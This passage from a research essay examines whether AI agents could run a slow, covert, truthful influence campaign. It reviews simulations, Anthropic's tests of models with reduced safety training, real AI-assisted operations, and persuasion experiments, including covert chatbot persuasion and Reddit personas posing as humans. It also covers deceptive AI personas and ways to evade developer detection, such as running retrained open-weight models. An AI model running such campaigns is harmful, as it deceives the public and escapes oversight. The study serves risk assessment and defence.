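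*Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) found that the opinions of simulated audiences drifted even without a campaign, in ways that depended on the topic. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) cites research in which simulated social media users often converged towards consensus instead of staying as divided as real ones. Comparing runs with and without a campaign accounts for the ordinary drift, but doesn't correct for an audience that is too easily persuaded.

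The attackers also made up an unrealistically large share of the accounts in most of the simulated networks. Their share was 9% in IO Factory, 20% in the study by Orlando and colleagues, and 29% in the main experiments by He and colleagues. If the port's region had 200,000 social media users, the campaign's 400 personas would be only 0.2% of them.

### Tests of Anthropic's models

AI companies can test whether a model can run a campaign and whether it agrees to. Anthropic first tested its Claude models on complete, autonomous influence operations before releasing two new models in spring 2026, according to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). With their normal training and safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and both would still have needed substantial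 human direction. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the Mythos Preview results, reports that the model could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself.

Later models did better. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated campaign lasting several weeks across multiple platforms. The model could create accounts, publish posts and track results, while account bans and activity limits tested whether it could recover. It had to depress turnout for a candidate in one scenario and inflame social divisions in the other. Anthropic used versions with reduced safety training to measure what the models could do if they didn't refuse.

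| Model with reduced safety training | Depress turnout (out of 32) | Inflame divisions (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1's median scores from eight attempts at the hardest setting fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher danger threshold. A model at that threshold can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

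Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer tell the strongest models apart, and other Claude models played the targets. The scores are strong evidence that the model can operate a campaign, but not that real people would come to trust its personas.

Both scenarios clearly broke Anthropic's rules, and the fully trained versions refused them. A truthful campaign might not trigger refusals as reliably, because a request for a short post about an official lorry forecast looks like ordinary writing, while a request to run 400 fake residents is openly deceptive. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* found that campaign models sometimes declined to argue for a position that conflicted strongly with the evidence. Agents that share only accurate facts would have less reason to decline.

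### Months of activity and accurate content

None of these simulations came close to the length of the port campaign. The simulations by Orlando and colleagues and by He and colleagues each ran for 50 rounds. If a round represented one post and each persona posted three times a day, 50 rounds would cover less than 17 days, while the port campaign would take 1,620 rounds. IO Factory measures time in simulation steps rather than days.

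Anthropic's simulation of several weeks is the closest match to such a campaign and the clearest test of recovery from account bans. Buitrago López and colleagues left moderation out of their simulation, and Olejnik and colleagues leave it for future work. But a simulation of several weeks can't show whether 400 personas would stay consistent through eighteen months of real news, changes to platform rules and conversations with suspicious residents.

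The studies paid even less attention to accuracy. IO Factory's controller checked whether an action was allowed, but not whether a post was true. In the study by Buitrago López and colleagues, the techniques for replying against an existing message included "Distort facts". The other studies gave agents a position or goal to advance without requiring accuracy.

A truthful campaign would be harder in one respect, because language models make factual mistakes. If 1% of the campaign's 25,920 posts about the port contained an error, about 259 posts would be false, and a fact-checker could catch any of them. The agents would have to check claims against reliable documents as well as write persuasively. These simulations did not measure how well they could do both over a long period.

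### Costs and open-weight models

Language model prices give a rough idea of what the writing would cost. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $50 per million written. At those prices, an agent that reads 5,000 tokens of memory and recent discussion before writing each 200-token post would cost about six cents per post.

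| Item | Tokens over 540 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before 648,000 posts | 3.24 billion | $32,400 |
| Writing 648,000 posts | 129.6 million | $6,480 |
| Total | 3.37 billion | $38,880 |

The agents would cost $38,880 over 540 days, which is $72 a day, or 6 cents a post. Human writers working a combined 100 hours a day at $10 an hour would cost $540,000 over the same period. The estimate for agents leaves out accounts, supervision and any lengthy reasoning before each post. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens for each post instead of 200, the total would rise to $97,200.

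A sponsor could also run an open-weight model on its own hardware. In the experiment by Orlando and colleagues, a round with 50 agents took about an hour on a machine with two data-centre graphics processors. At that speed, the machine could handle about 1,200 agent turns a day, the same as the number of daily posts in the port campaign.

Open-weight models attract sponsors less for their cost than because a sponsor can retrain one to refuse less often and the developer loses a chance to notice the campaign early. WDBO, a news outlet, quoted Anthropic as saying that it may see an operation on Claude while someone is still building it, before any posts circulate.

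Operators may not need the strongest models. Anthropic (2026) reported that only one of the misuse cases it described from December 2025 to August 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. IO Factory completed its campaigns with a 31-billion-parameter open-weight model, and Olejnik reports that it also worked with others, including Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2. But those runs did not test recovery from account removals, and Anthropic published scores only for its own models, so it is still unclear how well an open-weight model could keep a campaign going on a platform that removes its accounts.

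## What have real campaigns done so far?

Real influence operations have shown every feature of the port campaign, but the best-known cases show them separately. People ran campaigns built from true or uncheckable material for years before language models could write it. By 2026 most operators used AI for some part of their work, and a few reportedly left whole campaigns to agents, which worked fast and posted falsehoods. Most of these campaigns reached few real people, and the operators who reached the most people got their material into established news outlets.

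### Campaigns before AI agents

The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the 2016 Twitter operation, also ran accounts that posed as American local newspapers. Tim Mak of the broadcaster NPR counted 48 of them in *Russian Influence Campaign Sought to Exploit Americans' Trust in Local News* (2018). They had names such as El Paso Top News and Milwaukee Voice and shared genuine local stories. One account took the name of the Chicago Daily News, a paper that closed in 1978. The account opened in May 2014 and had about 19,000 followers by July 2016. The agency was probably building trust to use later.

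The Chinese government ran a far larger campaign of fabricated posts, which also contained little for fact-checkers to correct. King, Pan and Roberts studied leaked emails from one district's propaganda office in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017). The emails contained 43,757 posts, nearly all by government employees posing as ordinary citizens. About 80% were cheerleading, such as praise for the country or tributes to heroes of the revolution, and hardly any argued with critics. Extrapolating from this district, King and colleagues estimated that the government produced about 448 million such posts a year. That is 1.2 million a day, roughly a thousand times the output of the port campaign.

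A tribute to revolutionary heroes contains no checkable claim. But the posts came in bursts, often when officials feared unrest, and King and colleagues concluded that they were meant to change the subject. The port campaign, by contrast, is meant to keep residents thinking about the port.

Western governments have used covert personas too. In *Unheard Voice* (2022), the analysis company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described pro-US campaigns that had targeted the Middle East and Central Asia for almost five years. The personas posed as ordinary people or independent media outlets, and often shared reporting from US-funded broadcasters such as Voice of America. Meta later linked the network to people associated with the US military. Some of the content was dubious, including a story that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. The campaigns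 had little success. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and most posts got no more than a handful of likes.

According to Lawfare, a national security publication, the personas' posts included links to news sites sponsored by US Central Command, the military command for the Middle East. The sites disclosed the sponsorship, but usually on an About page and not in the social media posts that brought in most readers.

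### How investigators rate reach

AI companies usually describe an operation's reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, designed for the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the content spreads |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or one community on each of several platforms |
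| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models and rates eight of them, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, partly because the company stopped several operations before they built an audience.

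The scale measures how far content spreads, not how many people see it or whether they change their minds. This matters for slow campaigns, which aim to reach their target audience directly and don't need to spread further. If all 400 personas posted in one local community on one platform, the port campaign could get its 1.3 million views and still be in Category One.

Ratings can also be wrong. In October 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional.

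Operators have good reason to exaggerate their numbers, especially if they are selling a service. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics with about a thousand fake accounts on X. Its dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify these figures and rated the operation Category Two. A customer asked for a million artificial views of the prime minister's account.

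### Genuine news in covert campaigns

A Russian network aimed at Hungary used true stories to prepare for false ones. Meta found that the operators had created some of its Facebook Pages months in advance and posted legitimate news on them. A fact-checker who visited during those months would have found an ordinary news page. Just before the campaign, the operators renamed the dormant Pages all at once, then used them to promote AI-generated fabrications about opponents of the governing party, Fidesz, before the 2026 election. The network had only six accounts and four Pages, with about 15,200 followers.

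Another network, run from France and Spain, built its audience by buying patriotic ads that avoided politics. It then put political posts into the feeds of the people it had attracted in France and seven African countries. About 184,200 accounts followed its Pages. Meta linked the network to freelancers who were probably working for Russians.

In both cases the innocuous posts were only cover. The Russian organisation ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019, came closer to the port campaign by making genuine articles part of the message. One of its networks tried to improve Americans' opinion of Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president. It promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about him, placed favourable coverage on news sites that accept payment, and ran surveys asking whether Americans viewed him positively. The Reuters and Politico articles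 would have passed a fact-check, because the deception was in who was promoting them and why. The surveys also let the operators measure results, which is one step in the loop that agents would have to run.

Some of ANO Dialog's work was untruthful. In Moldova, the same network ran surveys with leading questions under the name of a fictitious research institute, then advertised the answers as reliable statistics. Its Facebook Pages had about 8,000 followers across all the countries it targeted.

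A separate ANO Dialog network supported a party in Armenia's June 2026 election. It repeatedly sent readers to authentic media sites for real news articles that suited its aims, which made its own accounts look more credible. One persona, probably AI-generated, was Ani, a 25-year-old in Berlin who promised honest opinions about Armenia. The characters in the network's AI-generated videos matched their profile photos, which Meta says would previously have taken considerable manual work.

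LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran the largest experiment in slanting real news. Anthropic traced about 70 false news sites to it, along with 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 accounts that posted comments. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency's software used Claude to write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from legitimate journalism. It sometimes turned one source story into versions with opposite political slants for different audiences. It also added political angles to stories that had none and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context.

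The agency seems to have served whichever clients were paying. The clearest sign of a pattern was a set of 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically supported its government. These made up 3.6% of all the articles, close to the 4% of the port campaign's posts that are about the port. But many of the other articles were slanted too, so they weren't just neutral cover. The sites also published fabricated stories under the names of invented journalists, so the network was only partly truthful. The network was large but drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic rated it Category Two.

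A pro-Ukrainian network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria also used language models to rewrite news. It filled its local news sites with these unique articles and mixed in material that supported Ukraine's military and attacked politicians it considered pro-Russian. According to Meta, only about 500 accounts followed the network's Instagram profiles.

A campaign can also start from a real grievance. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, whose posts built on Americans' existing worries about data centres and energy prices. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators invented US-based personas, and a suspected fake account posted an AI-edited image of a data centre. OpenAI put a related group of accounts, which posted about technology and tariffs, in Category One.

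### Borrowing an audience from real outlets

Getting a story into an existing news outlet has worked better than building a network of fake accounts. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes an Iranian operation that tried both. The operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict, and pitched the articles to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers.

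The same operators also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The false journalists averaged about one article each per month, so the more successful half of the operation was slow and low in volume.

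The articles' bylines were false, but it is harder to establish how truthful the articles were. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) refers to false narratives, though a long opinion article can combine accurate facts with a misleading conclusion.

The Russian operation in OpenAI's report went further and set up a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Staff in Latin America did much of the published research in good faith and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. An operation can therefore combine honest research with a hidden sponsor, as a campaign that shared only true facts about a port would do.

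But the operation's best-known success came from a forgery. Its operators reported that in May 2026 they sent schools in Lima a fake email claiming to be from the education authorities, asking them to hold events that mentioned the controversial Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. Newspapers in Peru and Poland covered the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to it. OpenAI rated the whole operation Category Five, the highest level it had seen since it began reporting. It also warned that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, as Bot Mutiny notes.

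OpenAI sees the same pattern in the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years. Those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. Anthropic likewise found that operations reached the most real people when state media distributed their material. Anthropic's only Category Four case was a Russian operation that broadcast daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic.

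An elaborate fake organization can still fail to attract an audience. Russian operators created the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank based in Israel, with AI-generated experts who appeared in photos and videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to promote the institute. The institute's Facebook Pages had about 200 followers when Meta removed them.

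### Campaigns that agents reportedly ran

In most of these cases, operators used AI as an assistant. For example, a Kenyan operator chose the political messages and then had Claude turn them into batches of 50 tweets. OpenAI found that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors.

One man in Bangladesh automated much more. His software used Claude to generate fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts, and other programs queued the finished videos for publication. The system ran with little supervision and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. All of them were made up to support the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and the man said that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic rated the operation Category Three. The software appears to have repeated a fixed routine, since nothing in Anthropic's description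 suggests that it studied its audience or changed its approach.

Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operation's members shared an AI agent with long-term memory files, which a long campaign would need. The files stored the group's doctrine, lists of approved sources and rules for managing accounts. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, though a committee still reviewed the output. The agent also read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operation's content included a fabricated news headline and video. The operation stayed in Category Two.

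The strongest claim of autonomy comes from the New York Times. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that Iran, China and Israeli groups connected Chinese open-weight models to agents. According to its sources, US officials and security researchers, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and quickly filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The officials said this was one of the first times agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. The sources also called the campaigns crude.

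*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the article, reports that the Iranian campaign's personas posed as Americans in major cities, shared popular memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of 2026.

A month earlier, Meta had described what looks like the same network. It removed 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts that posed as people in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta, ran meme pages and tagged journalists and politicians. About 79,400 accounts followed them. But Meta says only that AI generated some of the content, and does not mention agents opening the accounts. If the networks are the same, the officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked, or the article's general description of autonomous agents may only loosely fit this campaign. The campaign may also have included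 fewer falsehoods than the phrase "false posts" suggests, because memes and partisan opinions are not necessarily false.

The reprint also describes a campaign in which the Israeli company IntelEye created thousands of accounts in the summer of 2026. The accounts replied to discussions of Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026) ("The New Bot Army"), IntelEye confirmed to the Israeli press that it had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but said that the work was defensive research rather than an influence campaign. Posting on both sides is compatible with either defensive research or an attempt to inflame the debate.

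A possible American case involves a news site instead of social media personas. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes how an apparent reporter asked an advocacy group for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Model Republic concluded that the reporter was a bot, that AI had generated the site's content, and that some of its articles attacked critics of the AI industry. It also found links to a political firm that works for a campaign group Model Republic associates with OpenAI. The funding is an allegation, however, and the case offers little evidence about whether the articles were accurate.

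### Does any case combine all four features?

The table compares the main cases with the port campaign's four features: many true items, small audiences, a long duration and little human direction.

| Case | Who did the work | Truthfulness | Known duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian "local newspapers" | People | Genuine local news | At least two years | About 19,000 followers for one account |
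| Chinese government posts | People | Mostly praise, with little to check | 2013–2014 in the leaked emails | Audience unknown |
| Pro-US personas | People | Mixed | Almost five years | 19% of accounts had over 1,000 followers |
| ANO Dialog network promoting Dmitriev | People using AI | Genuine articles, paid coverage and slanted surveys | Not published | About 8,000 Page followers in all target countries |
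| Hungarian news Pages | People using AI | Genuine news, then fabrications | Months | About 15,200 followers |
| French agency's news sites | Software under human control | Slanted rewrites and fabrications | At least five months | Category Two |
| Iranian false journalists | People using AI | False bylines, accuracy of articles unclear | 15 months | Category Four |
| Russian research centre | People using AI | Genuine research and forgeries | Not published | Category Five |
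| Iranian personas in the US | Reportedly agents | Memes, opinions and reportedly false posts | Up to six months | Nearly 80,000 followers |

None of these campaigns combined all four features: slow pace, truthfulness, high volume and autonomy. The pro-US personas lasted long enough but needed people to run them, and the most autonomous campaigns were short and careless about accuracy. The French agency operated at high volume and automated much of its work, but it mixed real news with invented stories. The broader reviews by Schroeder and colleagues and by Meta did not report a campaign with all four features either.

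Some operators seem to be moving towards slower, less conspicuous work. Two Six Technologies, a US contractor, used machine learning to identify suspected Russian and Chinese influence accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, and found that they increasingly behaved like people. Cyber Security News reports that both countries' operators halved their number of posts, improved the quality, and reused old accounts for new campaigns. Each country kept between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout. The contractor classified the accounts itself, and the drop in posting is not evidence that the posts became more truthful.

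### Why the absence of a known case is weak evidence

The absence of a known case is weaker evidence that no such campaign exists if these campaigns are unlikely to be exposed. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one is under way. Hearing of none should lower that estimate to 9% if such campaigns had a 90% chance of exposure, but only to 47% if they had a 10% chance.

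Published reports would probably miss a slow, truthful campaign. They cover the campaigns that investigators caught, often because operators made mistakes, such as publishing nearly identical articles within minutes. AI companies mainly report on their own customers, which leaves out sponsors who use open-weight models. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its selection as the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse, so a patient campaign about a regional port might be left out.

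Lies also attract attention that true statements don't, since nobody needs to issue a denial when a resident correctly quotes a traffic forecast. Some of the Russian forgeries in Latin America spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, which gave journalists a reason to ask where the forgeries came from.

On the other hand, there may be few campaigns of this kind to find. A sponsor with a deadline, such as an election, has little use for a method that takes eighteen months. The Iranian operators reached Category Four with seven invented journalists and fewer than 100 articles, so a sponsor who wants a large audience may see no reason to manage 400 personas. Telling only the truth also restricts what a campaign can say, and the operators in most of these cases were willing to lie.

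The technology is also too new for us to learn much about it from known campaigns. The pro-US campaigns ran for almost five years before researchers described them publicly. An eighteen-month campaign that began in September 2026, when Anthropic published its strongest test results, would end in March 2028.

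## Does slow exposure change what people think?

Slow, covert exposure seems to change opinions only slightly. In the closest experiment, eight weeks of it had about a tenth of the effect of one open argument. Coordinated content has a clearer effect on which subjects people discuss. No published experiment has surrounded real people for months with seemingly independent neighbours who share selected facts, which is the port campaign's method.

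### Eight weeks of quiet argument

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. They chose universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, as the subject of the hidden persuasion because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally when people talk about jobs and money.

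Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- **Covert argument:** 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of basic income. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted.
- **No argument:** 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
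- **Open argument:** 632 people used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

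A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ from the average. The covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations was barely statistically significant. The 1-point shift in support was not statistically significant, because its margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

The effect also showed no sign of building up. Seven weekly surveys found no detectable shift in any week. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot many openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few openings, but their views shifted no further.

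The comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately and cancelled a follow-up survey that would have shown how long it lasted. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, after a month it would still be about four times the effect of the covert campaign.

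### How much of the message got through

Most of the covert group heard very little about basic income. The chatbot raised it in only 3.4% of their conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. The others encountered it in fewer than four conversations each, on average. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so Velez and colleagues gave all participants an economic news story and suggested topics to get them talking about money.

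Low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had three or four covert conversations in which basic income came up therefore read roughly 200 words about it over eight weeks, almost as many as people in the open conversation read in one sitting. Yet Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument moved the people who received it by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as the open conversation did.

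A passing remark in a conversation about something else may be easy to ignore. The effect may also fade between remarks. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before it. People chose when to use the chatbot, so these groups could have differed in other ways.

Some participants noticed what was going on. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and was slightly less willing to keep using it, but trusted it about as much.

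### From one chatbot to a feed

The port campaign would also expose people to its argument only occasionally. If the 1.3 million views of its posts about the port were spread evenly over a region with 200,000 social media users, each person would account for six or seven views in eighteen months. If the views all went to a fifth of those users, each would see about 32 posts, or one every 17 days. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the people who encountered the argument did so about once every 15 days.

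A campaign in a feed could be more effective than the chatbot was. Personas can post about lorries whenever they like, while the chatbot had to wait for an opening. Readers also see what look like many neighbours with their own reasons for worrying, rather than a single voice they know is a machine. The campaign would also last about ten times as long, although the chatbot's effect didn't grow over eight weeks, which is some evidence against a slow build-up.

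Other differences could make a feed less effective. A chatbot's remark comes in an answer the user asked for and probably reads, but people scroll past most posts. The chatbot also knew each person's view and argued the other side, while many of the port campaign's readers would already oppose the port.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of false personas in real feeds. Eady and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans about the agency's 2016 operation and matched their answers to the accounts they followed. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, and people saw far more posts from American news outlets and politicians than from the agency. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

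This result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. A simple comparison of two groups of 750 people has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Surveying the same people repeatedly, as Eady and colleagues did, is more precise, but a shift of a fraction of a point would still be very hard to detect. Exposure to the Russian posts also wasn't random, so exposed and unexposed people may have differed from the start.

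### When people do engage

AI can be very persuasive when people pay attention. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence raised its average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points, and each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Using information about the participant added less than half a point, so a campaign might gain little from tailoring its facts to each person.

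The models became less accurate as they included more information. With most instructions, 78% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Another model, told to make things up, produced more false claims and was no more convincing. A sponsor who checked every fact might therefore lose little persuasive power.

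Some participants only read a 200-word message written by the AI, which moved them by about 7 points. Conversations moved participants 41% to 52% more. The port campaign's posts are closer to these messages than to conversations, but they are shorter, and people can skip them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours, moved people's views by 8.3 points in a text conversation, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI was also over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

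Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, though both still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points. An AI persona posing as a neighbour would need similar limits to seem human, but a sponsor could run hundreds of such personas.

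AI was also more persuasive than ordinary political advertising in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested arguments for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Conversations with chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The chatbots had more chance to make their case, since they typically wrote 614 words and the video lasted a minute at most. Telling models to concentrate on information did not make them more persuasive overall, and it made GPT-4.1 noticeably less persuasive, so the link between facts and persuasion may depend on the model.

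All these experiments recruited people to take part in a conversation. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubted that many people would choose to sit through long, fact-heavy political discussions with an AI, and the small effect of the covert chatbot suggests their doubt was justified.

### AI personas on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided this problem in a disputed experiment on people who were already arguing. For several months in 2024 and 2025, they ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion, invite others to change it, and can award a "delta" to anyone who does. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the accounts earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters.

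The forum's members had not agreed to take part. Their moderators complained when they learned of the experiment, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish, so outsiders can't properly check the result. The result also comes from one of the few places online where people ask strangers to change their minds and can publicly say when it worked, whereas residents scrolling past complaints about a port haven't asked to be persuaded. But the experiment suggests that people on a real platform will accept AI personas as human and engage with them, which is relevant to the port campaign because its agents would also reply to residents.

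Simpler contact with strangers' accounts had much less effect in another experiment. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave Reddit users symbolic awards with a short message of praise or news that they had won a lottery. Some awards came from an account that appeared to belong to a person, and others from an account openly identified as a bot. None made users more active, and lottery awards from the bot seemed to make them less active. The experiment measured activity rather than opinions, so it is evidence only about whether a little artificial approval changes behavior.

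### A month of different news

The port campaign's method is more like a television channel's choice of stories than an argument with a chatbot. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* describes an experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla with 763 viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel. In September 2020, they paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch the rival channel CNN instead.

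Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that Broockman and Kalla were studying selective sharing by broadcasters, which they call partisan coverage filtering. Kalla says CNN did it too, and Columbia Journalism Review quotes him as saying that Fox covered the Abraham Accords, a set of agreements between Israel and Arab states, about fifteen times as much as CNN. The viewers therefore replaced one selection of facts with another.

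The swap changed some of their beliefs. The Washington Examiner's *All the news that partisans want to watch* reports that the viewers who switched became 6 percentage points more likely to believe that other countries had handled COVID-19 better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. These viewers moved towards the new material, although some theories of political psychology predict that unwelcome information will harden people's views, as Poliscidata's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* notes.

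This is good evidence that selection changes beliefs when it controls much of what people see. The viewers watched CNN for 5.8 hours a week, or about 25 hours in a month. A resident who spent ten seconds on each of 32 posts about the port would spend about five minutes on the campaign in eighteen months. The CNN viewers also needed payment to keep watching, and they went back to Fox when the payments stopped.

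### Changing what people talk about

A campaign can succeed without persuading anyone if it gets people to discuss the subject its operator prefers. Researchers call this agenda-setting. Residents who spend a year talking about lorries may come to judge the port by its traffic, even if no post changes their minds about whether traffic matters.

For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets and had groups of them publish articles on the same policy area in randomly chosen weeks. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote 13,166 extra posts about that area. The paper reports a 62.7% increase, but this is relative to one normal day's posts. Relative to a normal week's posts, the increase was about 9%. The articles were genuine journalism, which makes the experiment unusually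 relevant to a truthful campaign, but established outlets have readers and credibility that new personas lack.

Covert campaigns can have a similar effect. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University discuss their study of a Russian operation called Storm-1516. The operation invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and paid influencers to spread them. Most of the stories contained a word that people had hardly ever used about him before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could count how many posts on X that named Zelenskyy also contained that word.

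In the week after each of 11 stories appeared, an average of about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy were about that story. This count includes posts that repeat, mock or deny the story, so it measures attention, not belief. The stories were also false and sensational, and an accurate lorry forecast is much less likely to spread by itself.

The port campaign might not need its posts to spread, because a regional debate is so much smaller. If residents wrote 550 posts a day about the port, the campaign's 48 would already make up 8% of the total. Whether residents would then talk more about lorries depends on how many of them see the posts, and a count of posts doesn't measure that.

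*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that Linvill and Warren also contributed to, examines a Russia-linked website that started using AI. The site covered a wider range of topics after the change, and a survey of 880 American adults found its AI-generated articles as persuasive as its earlier ones, according to ScienceBlog.

### Apparent agreement

Synthetic consensus might influence people who would ignore any single post. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested how agreement among AI agents affects people. Each of the 127 participants discussed a factual statement and a question of values in a group chat with three agents. In one version, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, only one did. In a third, the agents who had supported the participant changed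 sides one after the other.

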